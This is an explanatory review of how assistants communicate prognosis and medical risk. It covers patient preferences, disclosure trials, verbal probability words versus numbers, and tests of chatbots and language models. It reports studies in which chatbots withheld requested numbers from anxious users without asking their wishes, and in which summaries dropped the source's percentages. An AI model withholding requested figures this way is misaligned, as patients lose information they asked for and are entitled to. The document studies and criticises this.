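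The patients who declined the figure scored slightly lower on an anxiety scale than those who wanted it, and they more often explained their preference by optimism, avoidance or trouble understanding the information. Declining was most common (45%) among people who thought death within the year very unlikely and least common (20%) among those who thought it very likely. Avoiding forecasts may keep people hopeful, or people who feel safe may see no need to ask. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

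Doctors were poor at guessing which patients wanted a prognosis. Their guesses agreed with patients' stated wishes at a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All of them had met the patient at least once, so they had more to go on than an assistant with a few typed lines. Group averages don't help much either. Women declined the one-year figure more often than men (37% against 25%), but a rule that withheld it from women would be wrong for 63% of them.

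Whether patients want a prognosis also varies with their illness and with how the question is worded. In *Discussing life expectancy with surgical patients*, Clarke, Kennedy and MacDonagh (2008) surveyed 120 outpatients in south-west England, regardless of diagnosis. If doctors could calculate their life expectancy and chance of survival, 58% would want to know both and 36% would want to know neither. In *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, 88% of about 90 patients wanted to hear their prognosis, but the question covered the chance of a cure as well as the time they had left.

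Patients who want to know everything about their condition may not want to know how long they are likely to live. *Delivering Prognostic News to Older People with Chronic Disease* (Lewis, Hammill and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 139 people on the wards of two Sydney hospitals, nearly all of them patients aged 70 or over. While 71% wanted to know everything about how their condition would develop, fewer than half picked survival time from a list of topics. The benefits of treatment were the most popular choice. *Patients’ Preferences for Information About the Benefits and Risks* describes a decision aid that let people with advanced breast or colorectal cancer accept or refuse each type of information. Nearly all accepted information on side effects and the chance that the tumour would respond, and three quarters accepted information on survival. An assistant should therefore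 ask separately whether a patient wants to know about survival.

Some patients who want a prognosis don't want it as a number. All the patients in the focus groups for *Head and neck cancer patients’ preferences for individualized prognostic information* thought it at least somewhat important to hear about their life expectancy, but only some wanted figures such as five-year survival rates. Most preferred a general statement, such as that the cancer could be treated well. Participants often did not understand the term "five-year survival" or confused it with the chance of a cure.

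Preferences about prognosis differ on average between cultures, but a patient's culture doesn't determine what that patient wants. According to *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia*, Asian patients are less keen than Western ones to discuss life expectancy, and doctors in Asia have traditionally told the family instead. But in *TO TELL OR NOT TO TELL*, Lou and Liu's (2022) survey of 571 older people in Shanghai, 34% wanted control over their own diagnosis and 50% held conflicting values. In *Cancer Survivors' Experiences With and Preferences for Medical Information Disclosure*, a survey of Indonesian support groups, only a minority wanted an estimate of their life expectancy, yet three quarters wanted to hear about their illness from a doctor rather than relatives. An assistant that chose its default from the user's language or country would misjudge what many people want.

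### Whether talking about prognosis does harm

Doctors often withhold a prognosis because they fear it will devastate the patient or damage their relationship. In the study of 590 Americans, patients who recalled an estimate were sadder than the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once researchers allowed for age, illness and other factors. They were also no more worried, and they rated their doctors just as highly. But doctors chose whom to tell and may have chosen patients who seemed able to cope, a bias that only a randomised trial can remove.

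The VOICE trial randomised 38 American oncologists, who treated 265 patients with advanced cancer (Epstein, Duberstein and colleagues, 2017, *Effect of a Patient-Centered Communication Intervention on Oncologist-Patient Communication, Quality of Life*). The doctors in one group had under two hours of training with actors who played patients. Their patients had an hour of coaching, a list of questions to choose from and up to three follow-up calls. The other doctors and patients had none of this.

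Recorded consultations improved by 0.64 standard deviations on a combined score, a fairly large effect. But the training did not significantly reduce disagreement between doctors and patients about the chance of surviving two years. Each estimated that chance on a scale with steps such as 90%, 75%, 50% and 25%, and the researchers counted a gap of two steps or more as disagreement. Disagreement occurred in 59% of pairs with the training and 62% without. The training also made no significant difference to quality of life, the doctor-patient relationship or the use of aggressive treatment near death.

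One reason may be that the training added only 1.4 statements about prognosis or treatment choices to a typical visit. But patients who disagree with their doctor's estimate haven't always misunderstood it. A patient can know that her doctor's estimate is 25% and still expect to do better.

A different approach is to train clinicians to ask seriously ill patients about their goals and values. *Effect of the Serious Illness Care Program in Outpatient Oncology* (2019) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 91 clinicians and 278 patients with advanced cancer. The two main outcomes were whether care matched patients' goals and how peaceful patients felt at the end of life. The researchers could measure these in only 64 patients and found no difference between the trial groups.

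Distress fell, however. After 14 weeks, 5.0% of patients in the programme had moderate to severe anxiety, compared with 10.2% under usual care. For depression, the rates were 10.6% in the programme and 20.8% under usual care. The improvement in anxiety lasted to 24 weeks, but by then the difference in depression was too small to rule out chance. These were secondary outcomes in a small trial, so the results may well overstate the effect. Neither trial had hope as a main outcome, and peacefulness is only a rough substitute for it.

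Dong, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer*, reviewed 13 studies with 1,780 patients. Eight found no overall improvement in patients' understanding of their prognosis, and the reviewers rated ten as having a high risk of bias. The best evidence that telling patients their prognosis can improve their understanding is a trial of a take-home decision aid with 207 colorectal cancer patients in Australia and Canada. Those given the aid understood their prognosis better than the comparison group. Understanding also improved in a study of 460 patients in which nurses first assessed whether each person was ready for the conversation. That result is consistent with asking first, but the programme also included booklets, a video and family discussions, which may explain the improvement instead.

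Other trials have tried to make the conversation happen or to improve what doctors say. Takvorian, Scott and colleagues (2024) tested prompts to clinicians, to patients or to both, among 163 clinicians and 4,450 patients. They measured whether a serious-illness conversation took place, not what the patient understood. An earlier trial, *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, is closer to AI because it sent clinicians a computer model's estimates of each patient's risk of death.

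The trials therefore give little support to the fear that talking about prognosis harms patients. Still, people who would hate such a conversation have good reason not to join a study about it, and fewer than half of the eligible patients joined the Serious Illness Care Program trial. Van der Velden and colleagues call for research on how disclosure affects people who prefer not to know. All of these trials also involved a clinician, which is very different from a patient reading a figure on a phone.

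### The right not to know

A patient's right not to know is her claim that nobody should give her information about her own health against her wishes. The best argument for it is that an assistant can still give her a withheld number later, but she cannot unlearn one she has been told.

But someone who reasons this way about every patient will tell hardly anyone their prognosis. *Life expectancy discussions in a multisite sample of Australian medical oncology outpatients* cites a study in which 47% of the patients who wanted to know their life expectancy did not find out, while 4% received information they did not want. Asking takes an assistant very little time, so it has less reason than a doctor to guess what a patient wants to know.

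A harder objection is that patients need some information to make a decision. The invented patient can't decide whether to take a drug if she knows nothing about what it does, but she can refuse part of the information. The assistant could tell her that "about 4 more women in every 100 are alive after ten years if they take it" without revealing that 16 of the 100 die anyway. She could then hear about the 3 serious complications and decide without learning her own chance of survival.

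Patients who decline a prognosis can also change their minds. Danish researchers recorded serious-illness conversations with blood cancer patients for *Navigating prognostic dialogue during serious illness conversations*. According to AMJ's *Prognostic Dialogue in Serious Illness Care*, patients and relatives moved back and forth between seeking clarity and avoiding distressing details. An assistant that stored "does not want prognosis" as a permanent setting would miss these changes.

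### Ask, tell, check

Teachers of medical communication often break a hard conversation into asking, telling and checking. An assistant can follow the same order, but at each step it misses things that a doctor in the room would notice.

The assistant should start by asking what the patient already knows, with a question such as "What has your doctor told you so far?" Her answer may also supply details that a risk calculator needs. But a text assistant can't tell who is typing, and if she leaves out the stage of her cancer, it can't tell whether she never knew it, forgot it or can't bear to type it.

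The assistant should ask every patient how much they want to know about their prognosis and in what form, and should ask about survival separately. It should offer figures, a general answer or nothing for now, and make the last sound as normal as the others. If it asked only when the outlook was poor, the question would reveal that. A doctor might notice that a patient looked at her husband before saying yes, but a voice assistant can only hear the pause and can't tell whether she was afraid or distracted.

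Some patients will never raise the subject. "I've never dared ask how long I might live," one patient says in *Information preferences of patients with chronic blood cancer*, adding that they might not want to know. Several of the Americans over 75 in *A Strategy to Prepare Primary Care Clinicians for Discussing Stopping Cancer Screening* said they would not bring up life expectancy themselves but would be glad if their doctor did. An assistant that only answers questions will miss these people. To reach them, an assistant can mention once that it is able to talk about the outlook, without pressing further.

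The assistant should give one figure at a time, with its outcome, time horizon and reference class, and then stop. A doctor can see a patient's face change after the first sentence and slow down, but a text assistant that sends six paragraphs can't detect which of them the patient read. Spoken figures can be misheard, since "sixteen" and "sixty" sound alike, and the patient can't look back to check.

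An assistant can check a patient's understanding by asking her to say in her own words what the figure means for her, a method called teach-back. It should not rely on a typed "ok thanks", which could come from someone who has understood or from someone in tears. One check may not be enough. In *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability*, lung cancer patients who had heard both recently and earlier that their disease was incurable had about five times the odds of understanding this three months later as those who had heard it only recently. The estimate is very imprecise (interval 1.3 to 20), but it suggests that an assistant should be ready to return to the subject in a later chat.

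When a patient shows emotion, the assistant should respond to it before adding facts. Doctors often fail to do this. In VOICE, untrained doctors averaged fewer than one response to emotion per visit, and training raised that number by 71%, or only 0.6 per visit. An assistant that reads text can recognise fear when a patient writes "I'm scared", but it can't tell that she is crying when she writes "what are the side effects". A voice assistant may pick up sobbing, but a flat, quiet voice could mean despair or simply that a child is asleep nearby.

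The last step is to offer the patient someone to talk to, such as the nurse on the oncology ward's phone line, and to give the number and its hours. "Please consult your doctor" is little help at the weekend. The assistant can't see whether the patient is alone or whether the nurse answers, but it can ask about both. Lewis and colleagues found that 76% of respondents liked the idea of hearing bad news from a doctor and getting a written summary to keep. An assistant could help write that summary, or a list of questions for the appointment.

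### "Am I going to be all right?"

Suppose the invented patient types this question to an assistant that has her details and a validated calculator. She could mean many things by it, so the assistant asks whether she is thinking about how long she is likely to live, what the drug might do to her, or something else. She answers that she wants to know if she'll live. The assistant then offers to give her figures, give her a general answer, or leave the subject for now.

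If she asks for figures, an acceptable reply is: "Of 100 women of your age and stage who take the extra drug after surgery, 84 are alive ten years later and 16 have died. Without the drug, 80 are alive. Nobody can tell which group you will be in. Shall I go on to the side effects, or stop there?" The assistant can leave the 3 serious complications until she answers, although they matter as much to her decision.

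If she wants a general answer, the assistant could say, "The outlook is good. Most women in your position are alive ten years after the operation, and the drug improves the chances a little. Some women do die of the cancer. I have the figures if you want them later." This is vague, since "most" could mean 55 or 95 in 100, but it is true and doesn't promise she will be one of the survivors.

If she says she would rather not know, the assistant could reply, "Then I won't bring it up. I can still explain what taking the drug involves, or help you write down questions for your doctor. You can ask me about the outlook whenever you like." It then has to keep that promise, so if she asks about side effects ten minutes later, it shouldn't link to a page with a survival curve at the top.

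"You'll be fine" would be wrong for all three preferences, because 16 of 100 women like her will not be. "Only your doctor can answer that" would be wrong if she had asked for figures, because it declines to answer. The assistant also shouldn't keep asking which she prefers. If she ignores the choices and writes "just tell me if I'll be ok", it is sensible to give the general answer.

### When a relative asks

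Families look online for answers to questions like a daughter's "How long has my mum got?" The Chinese relatives interviewed for *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* supplemented what doctors told them with information from their wider community and online sources. They usually decided among themselves whether to tell the patient. In *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, most clinicians in two northern Chinese cities said they would tell the family first if they were unsure of the family's wishes. In Iran, 81 of 127 caregivers in *Communication with cancer patients* said nobody had ever talked to the patient about the cancer.

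An assistant can explain the typical outlook for a disease to a patient's daughter as it would to anyone, because that information is public. But sharing a figure calculated from her mother's records should require the mother's permission. A typed "she's fine with it" from the daughter can't establish that, so an assistant linked to records should rely on permission the mother gave in advance. The assistant also can't know who will open the chat next. If mother and daughter share a tablet, the mother may see a forecast she never asked for.

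The daughter may want help in hiding the truth. The assistant shouldn't write a false explanation of the treatment for her, and it can point out that concealment often fails. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* cites a 2021 survey in which 19.7% of cancer patients had worked out a diagnosis that nobody had told them. Some patients then pretend not to know, to protect the relatives who are protecting them. A better suggestion is that the daughter ask her mother how much she would like to hear. (What the law says about withholding is a separate question.)

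### Alone at night

The argument for making a patient wait until morning is that the figure will be the same then and someone may be with her. But she is an adult who has asked, and if the assistant refuses, she can type the question into a search engine and get results without any questions first. A prognosis can also upset a patient without harming her. Patients in a British hospital, interviewed for *‘It’s given us the opportunity’*, found serious-illness conversations worthwhile, and their distress at the time did not last. However, they were talking to a clinician in person, and nobody knows how much of the comfort came from that.

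A reasonable compromise is to ask whether the patient wants the figure now or when she has company, and to give it if she says now. The assistant should continue the conversation afterwards and offer a phone line that is open at night. If she writes that she wants to die, survival figures can wait, and the assistant should get her to a crisis service or another person who can help.

### When the portal gets there first

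Hospital portals, the websites where patients read their records, can release a result before anyone has discussed it with the patient. Suppose a patient opens hers on a Friday evening, finds "10-year mortality risk: 16%" and pastes the line into an assistant. She has already seen the number, but she can still choose whether to have it explained.

If she does, the assistant should start by explaining that 16% means that, of 100 women like her, 16 die within ten years and 84 are still alive. The line leaves out whether the calculation assumed that she takes the drug, and without the drug her risk would be 20%. The assistant shouldn't guess, but it can suggest that she ask the clinic on Monday and help her write the message.

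The hospital could avoid much of this by letting patients choose whether to see the score, as the decision aid for breast and colorectal cancer did with each kind of information. One button could read "See my survival estimate now" and another "Wait for my appointment", as long as patients see the same two buttons whether their scores are good or bad.

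## Words such as "rare" and "likely" compared with numbers

Of 100 women who take the invented patient's drug, 3 have a serious complication within ten years. Under the labelling scheme the European Commission proposed for medicine leaflets in 1998, a side effect with a 3% chance is "common". But when researchers ask lay people what percentage "common" means in health information, the average answer is about 59%. A patient who read the word that way would think the drug saves 4 women in 100 and seriously harms 59, and she would be sensible to refuse it.

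Words such as "common", "rare" and "likely" are called verbal probability terms. The European scheme for describing side effects gives five such terms fixed meanings. "Very common" means 10% or more, "common" 1% to 10%, "uncommon" 0.1% to 1%, "rare" 0.01% to 0.1%, and "very rare" below 0.01%. A sixth label, "not known", is for side effects whose frequency can't be estimated from the data. Four of the five terms cover chances below 10%, which suits a list of side effects but doesn't match how most people use these words.

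### What people take the words to mean

The 59% comes from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies and 145 terms. The table below compares the review's averages with the European scheme. It also includes results from *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025), in which four chatbots were instructed to give a single number for each word.

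| Word | European scheme | Average lay reading | Average of four chatbots | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4% | 2–6% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 18% | 12% | 10–15% |
| Unlikely | none | 18% | 19% | 18–21% |
| Possible | none | 43% | 30% | 14–56% |
| Common | 1–10% | 59% | 36% | 17–66% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% | 65% | 42–80% |
| Probable | none | 70% | 70% | 63–75% |
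| Likely | none | 72% | 69% | 67–74% |
| Usual | none | 75% | 42% | 15–53% |
| Very likely | none | 84% | 82% | 77–90% |

On average, lay readers take "rare" to mean a 10% chance, which is at least a hundred times the scheme's definition. They also barely distinguish "common" from "very common". No word in the table suits a 3% chance, because people would overestimate it even if it were called "rare".

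Averages also hide how much people differ. Individual readings of "rare" ran from 0% to 80%, and of "common" from 10% to 100%, so one patient can take "rare" to mean a bigger chance than another takes "common" to mean. Readings of "very likely" averaged 84% but ran from 20% to 100%. The invented patient's chance of being alive in ten years is 84% with the drug and 80% without it, and "very likely" would be a fair description of either. A doctor who used it for both would leave out the 4-point difference the patient has to decide about.

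The 59% probably overstates how badly this patient would misread her leaflet. People give lower numbers when they know the event is serious, with "common" averaging 43% for severe events and 50% for mild ones. Still, 43% is more than four times the highest chance the scheme allows for the word. In two studies with 1,053 participants, about 70% of people gave a figure outside the official range, and participants did worse on the words for rarer events.

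### How the words affect decisions

The best evidence that misreading a risk word affects people's choices, and not only their survey answers, comes from *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), which pooled ten randomised trials. Participants each read a short leaflet about a drug, and the leaflets differed only in whether they gave the chance of side effects as one of the scheme's words or as a number.

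People who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its chance about 35 percentage points higher than people who read a number instead. The gap was 32 points for "very common", 11 for "uncommon" and 10 for "rare". Readers of the numbers were more satisfied with the leaflet, by about half a point on a six-point scale. They were also more willing to take the drug, by 1.45 points when the side effect was "very common", 0.90 when it was "common" and 0.39 when it was "rare".

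People who read a number often misjudged the risk too. Between 9% and 50% of them gave the correct chance when asked for it, and most of the others guessed too high. Büchter and colleagues suggest that low numeracy is one reason, and that people may also think their own risk is above average.

Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials. Almost all the participants were only imagining that they were ill, and they answered straight after reading. The trials tested only the European words, so they show that this scheme misleads people but don't show whether other words would.

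A later review by Ancker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about decisions. They graded the evidence as strong that words affect what people intend to do more than numbers do, and 8 of the 10 findings they counted pointed that way. For example, people are less likely to take a drug when its side effect is described as "rare" than when it is described as occurring in 0.1% of people. The two reviews share many trials, so they are not independent. The later review's abstract also leaves words out of its list of formats with good evidence of an effect on behaviour, which doesn't match the grade in the body.

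Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that words outside the European scheme also change how big a chance seems, but sometimes the word made it seem bigger than the number did and sometimes smaller. In one good study, people who read words thought the chance was lower than people who read percentages did. A designer therefore can't correct for the effect by assuming that words always make a chance seem bigger.

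Wording that affects patients' intentions more is not necessarily better. The word "common" would probably give the invented patient a false idea of the harm and put her off a drug that improves her chance of survival. A drug company's assistant could mislead her in the opposite direction by calling the benefit "likely" when only 4 women in 100 gain it.

Tailoring risk information to the patient may make her estimate of the risk less accurate if no number is given. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* compared words alone with words plus numbers, and personalised risks with general ones. People who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates, especially for small chances. They were also less accurate about personalised risks than about general ones, a difference that did not appear when numbers were added. An assistant that tells a patient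 "for someone like you, this is uncommon" may therefore leave her with a less accurate idea of her risk than a general leaflet would.

### The case for words

Many doctors describe risk in words rather than numbers. In one survey cited in the 2021 review, about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. In another, family doctors used numbers or graphics to describe heart risk in only 27% of visits.

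One reason for using words is a belief that patients can't handle numbers, and some patients do find them hard. People with low numeracy may be less comfortable with numerical risks, and the 2021 review cites research showing that people with more education or numeracy want numbers more. Words are also quick to say and easy to remember. A patient who forgets "84 in 100" may still remember that her outlook is good, and she may base her decision on that gist. This only helps if the gist is right, and most people get the wrong one from "common".

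Some patients prefer words. In one of the reviewed studies, 28% of 210 Australian cancer outpatients wanted words alone, 16% wanted numbers alone, 38% wanted both, and the rest had no preference. But in 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences the 2021 review compared, a majority wanted numbers, either alone or with words. Ancker and colleagues think the evidence on preferences is weak and doesn't show that preferences are stable, which is another reason to ask each patient.

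Words also suit the person giving the forecast, which is a worse reason to use them. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes a finding from several studies that people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. Words take less effort and are harder to prove wrong. If an assistant tells 1,000 patients that a complication is "unlikely" and 200 of them have it, its developer can say that the word was accurate, whereas a forecast of "3 in 100" would be clearly wrong.

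### Putting a word beside the number

One compromise is to give both the word and the number, as in "common (3 in 100)". Mandel and Irwin tested this with 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States. Participants read an intelligence analyst's forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half would survive, or that half would die. Others read the same word with a range, such as "likely (60% to 90%)", or the range alone. Everyone first saw a table of the words in NATO's official scheme, and most saw a version that included the ranges.

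The participants then estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind. Among those who had seen the full table, 40% of the people given only a word chose a figure inside its official range, compared with 69% of those given the range, with or without the word.

Of those who had only a word, 37% answered about 50%, and the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same. The forecast's mention of "half" of the civilians may have prompted some answers of 50%, but the groups with ranges read the same phrase and seldom gave that answer. People who looked at the table again before answering did better with words, but still worse than people who had the numbers in the sentence. An assistant therefore can't prevent these misreadings by linking to a glossary. The experiment wasn't about health, and patients may read a forecast about their own lives more carefully.

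Adding a word to a number may even do harm. Mandel and Irwin cite a trial by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment, in which some people read only "up to 1 in 10" and others read the same figure with the word "common". Both groups overestimated the risk, but the group that saw the word overestimated it by far more. Büchter and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in the one trial they found of a format combining words and numbers. Ancker and colleagues found only three results on combined formats, which were inconsistent, and graded the evidence insufficient.

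The order of the word and the number may matter too. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues in which people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of extreme outcomes that would hardly ever happen or never had. When people read "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers were spread fairly evenly above and below the correct one. The researchers concluded that people give most weight to whatever comes first.

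When real leaflets combine a word with a number, the number is often the top of the range that word covers. A Vanderbilt Health news report on the chatbot study defines "common" as up to 1 in 10. If a patient with a 3% risk reads "common: may affect up to 1 in 10 people" and remembers 10%, she will think her risk is more than three times what it is. An assistant that can find the actual figure should give it instead of the range.

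### When patients ask a chatbot what a word means

Patients who read "common" in a leaflet may well ask a chatbot what it means. In March 2025, Jackson and colleagues simulated such questions by giving ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 800 prompts each about the ten words in the table. Some questions concerned a severe condition and others a mild one, and some included anxious language.

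In the first experiment, the questions were written as an ordinary user might write them. The researchers counted how often each chatbot abstained, giving no number for the word. These were the percentages:

| Chatbot | All questions | Severe condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0 | 95.2 | 94.2 |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |

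Severe illness multiplied the odds of abstaining by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With the 4.63 increase, a chatbot that abstained on half of its calmly worded questions would abstain on about 82% of the anxious ones. The effects varied between chatbots. Gemini hardly ever gave a number, so neither factor could make it abstain much more often.

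Anxious questions also got answers that were 69% longer and slightly easier to read, but less likely to include a number. Leaving out numbers may be tactful, since a person who writes in panic may want comfort first. But the chatbots did not ask whether patients wanted a figure, so anxious patients who did want one were less likely to get it.

An assistant can be right to leave out a number, because "rare" has more than one definition. On a European leaflet it means less than 1 in 1,000, while a "rare disease" in the United States is one that affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, which Vanderbilt Health calculates as fewer than 1 in 1,650. A doctor who says "rare" may have neither definition in mind. An assistant that doesn't know where the word came from should ask, or give the official meaning and say whose it is, because only repeating that "it doesn't happen often" gives the patient no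 new information.

In the second experiment, Jackson and colleagues required the chatbots to give a single probability. The results, in the first table, are much closer to lay people's interpretations than to the European scheme. For "common", the answers ranged from 17% (Claude) to 66% (Gemini), all above the scheme's limit of 10%. A patient who took "common" to mean 59% and checked with Gemini would have been told that she was about right. Vanderbilt Health's report describes this as chatbots amplifying the public's misunderstandings.

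For 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word, the number also changed significantly when the question was anxious or the condition severe. A leaflet's definition of a word doesn't change with the reader's emotional state.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced all four chatbots. Nobody seems to have repeated the abstention test on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether today's assistants still withhold numbers from anxious patients. But researchers have tested how newer models match words to numbers.

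Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 probability words to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked for a number from 0 to 100 for each word. The models ranked the words in the same order as people, but tended to give higher numbers. The biggest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested older models and also found that they attach more certainty than people to words such as "possible".

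If a model uses a word to mean a higher chance than the reader thinks it means, the reader will underestimate the risk. Petridis and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant that reassures a patient too much by calling side effects "unlikely". But the words they studied had no medical context. In the medical questions that Jackson and colleagues asked, chatbots took "possible" to mean a 30% chance, compared with 43% for lay people. Whether patients underestimate or overestimate a risk therefore seems to depend on the model and the setting.

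Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25, and four small models did worse. The best results are good for a vocabulary of a few words. But the invented patient's drug adds 4 points to her chance of survival, so even the most consistent model's average error is larger than the drug's whole benefit.

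An assistant that takes a prediction from a risk calculator has to describe both how likely the outcome is and how certain the prediction is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 and six small open models on this task.

The study tested a language model on 100 made-up predictions. The most likely probability ranged from 5% to 95%, and the hypothetical number of past cases behind each prediction ranged from 50 to 950. For each prediction, the language model received 100 sample values, as if from a statistical model that had produced a range of answers, and a short story about, for example, cancer, a drug allergy or a flood. It had to choose one of seven terms for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for certainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

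Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored each model on whether its words followed the order of the numbers. Suppose a model calls predictions of 15% and 55% "unlikely" and predictions of 45% and 85% "likely". There are four ways to pair an "unlikely" prediction with a "likely" one. The "likely" prediction is higher in three of them, but in the fourth it is 45% and the "unlikely" one is 55%. The model gets three out of four, then loses marks for the five words it never used. The final score runs from 0 to 1. They call it calibration, but it does not compare predictions with what happens to patients.

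GPT-5.4 had an order score of 0.96 for the likelihood words and gave the same answer every time it saw the same input. The next best models were the two versions of Qwen3, at 0.78 and 0.70. An order score doesn't measure whether "likely" stands for a sensible number, so the study also compared the words with ranges set by experts. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and the other models by 24 to 41.

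On the certainty words, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. All the models used mid-range words such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data. Giving them the two underlying figures directly did not help, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the word, not doing the arithmetic.

The score of 0.37 is probably too harsh. The researchers point out that their scoring penalises a model for avoiding extreme words, which may be sensible caution in medicine. Even the least certain predictions in the test had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so it is hard to see when a model should have said "completely uncertain". The scoring also ranked certainty by the hypothetical number of past cases. For the same number of cases, sample values near 0% or 100% lie closer together than values near 50%, so a model that judged certainty by the spread of the values it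 was shown would lose marks. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues rescored the answers using the variance, a measure of that spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

A score of 0.57 is still much lower than 0.96. In another check with five words in each list, GPT-5.4's score fell to 0.79 for likelihood, and no model scored above 0.24 for certainty. The predictions were artificial, the prompts were all in English, and models had to choose from a list, whereas a real chatbot writes whole paragraphs. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also didn't test whether patients would understand the words as GPT-5.4 does. Even so, their results suggest that an assistant should give the range and the number of patients behind a prediction instead of describing it as "fairly certain".

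### Losing the numbers in a source

An assistant can also leave out numbers it has been given. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews studied what happens when a doctor uploads documents to ChatGPT and asks for a summary of a procedure's risks for an average patient. For each of six procedures, from ultrasound to chemotherapy, they used a patient article from Harvard Health and a scientific paper that contained percentages the article lacked.

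When ChatGPT was given only the paper, its summaries left out every percentage. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients and fatigue in 90%, but the summary said that patients "may feel very tired or weak". A reader could take that to mean that nearly all patients have these effects or that hardly any do. When ChatGPT was given both documents with the same request, the summaries included none of the papers' 30 figures. When the request named both files and said ChatGPT could include useful details from the paper, the summaries included 27 of the 30.

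GPT-4 and GPT-5 gave about the same results, but the researchers ran each condition only once per model. They date all the tests to December 2024, before GPT-5 existed, so at least one date is wrong. The finding is still easy to believe, because the basic request was for something short and easy to understand, and a model may well treat percentages as difficult.

A figure that appears in the summary isn't necessarily a good one. Ahamed and colleagues did not check whether the summaries were clinically accurate or whether patients understood them. They counted the chemotherapy summary's mention of fasting before treatment as a success, though patients shouldn't try this idea from the paper based only on a chatbot's summary. Naming a source in the prompt gets its contents into the answer, including parts a doctor would have left out.

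Many medical leaflets also leave out numbers. *PlainPairs* (2026) compared the texts that American drug labels provide for prescribers and for patients, and found that 91.5% of the prescribers' sections on adverse reactions contained a percentage, but only 3.3% of Medication Guides, one of the main types of patient leaflet, did. A patient who photographs her Medication Guide for an assistant will usually give it no figures, so the assistant has to look up the prescribers' version to answer her.

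### A rule for assistants

On this evidence, if the assistant has a reliable number and the patient wants to know her chances, it should state the number with its outcome, time horizon and reference class, and never use a word in its place. Any word it adds should come after the number. For example, "3 in 100 women who take this drug have a serious complication within ten years, which is a small chance" is better than "serious complications are uncommon". The advice about order is tentative because it comes from experiments on only the word "unlikely".

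If the patient mentions a risk word she has read or heard, the assistant should explain it. For the invented patient, it could write, "Your leaflet calls this side effect 'common'. On European leaflets, that means it affects between 1 and 10 in 100 people. For your drug, it is about 3 in 100." This corrects her misunderstanding without implying that she was foolish to be alarmed.

Developers shouldn't rely on the model to give numbers unprompted. They can name the calculator or study in the model's instructions, require its figures in the answer, and use a separate check to confirm that the reply's figure matches the source. They can also ask the same question in a calm and a frightened tone and see whether the number disappears or changes. Frightened patients should get figures unless they have said they don't want them.

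When there is no reliable number, the assistant can say that how often the side effect happens is "not known", the sixth label in the European scheme. "Possible" isn't a neutral substitute, because people read it as 43% on average, and a number the assistant made up would be worse.

The evidence for the rule is also stronger for harms than for survival. Nearly all the trials that compared words with numbers were about side effects, and Büchter and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether words can describe benefits. In the table, lay people and chatbots nearly agree on "likely" and "very likely", the words a doctor would use for good survival chances. Words may therefore mislead patients less about survival, but they would still be too coarse to distinguish an 80% chance from an 84% chance.

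Doctors choose words most often for patients with low numeracy, but the studies in the 2021 review recorded too little about their participants to show whether words serve these patients any better than numbers. Mandel and Irwin found that less numerate people's interpretations were further from the intended meaning overall, but their experiment doesn't show that words alone would have helped. An assistant can give such a patient the number and check her understanding with teach-back.

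## Percentages, frequencies and framing

The hypothetical patient's drug raises the share of women alive after ten years from 80 in 100 to 84 in 100. An assistant can derive at least seven true statements from those two figures by simple arithmetic, so it still has to choose which number to give her.

| Statement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| "Survival rises from 80% to 84%" | the two chances as percentages |
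| "80 of 100 women are alive without the drug and 84 with it" | the two chances as frequencies |
| "Survival rises by 4 percentage points" | 84 − 80 |
| "The drug cuts deaths by 20%" | (20 − 16) ÷ 20 |
| "The drug raises survival by 5%" | (84 − 80) ÷ 80 |
| "25 women have to take the drug for one more to be alive" | 1 ÷ 0.04 |
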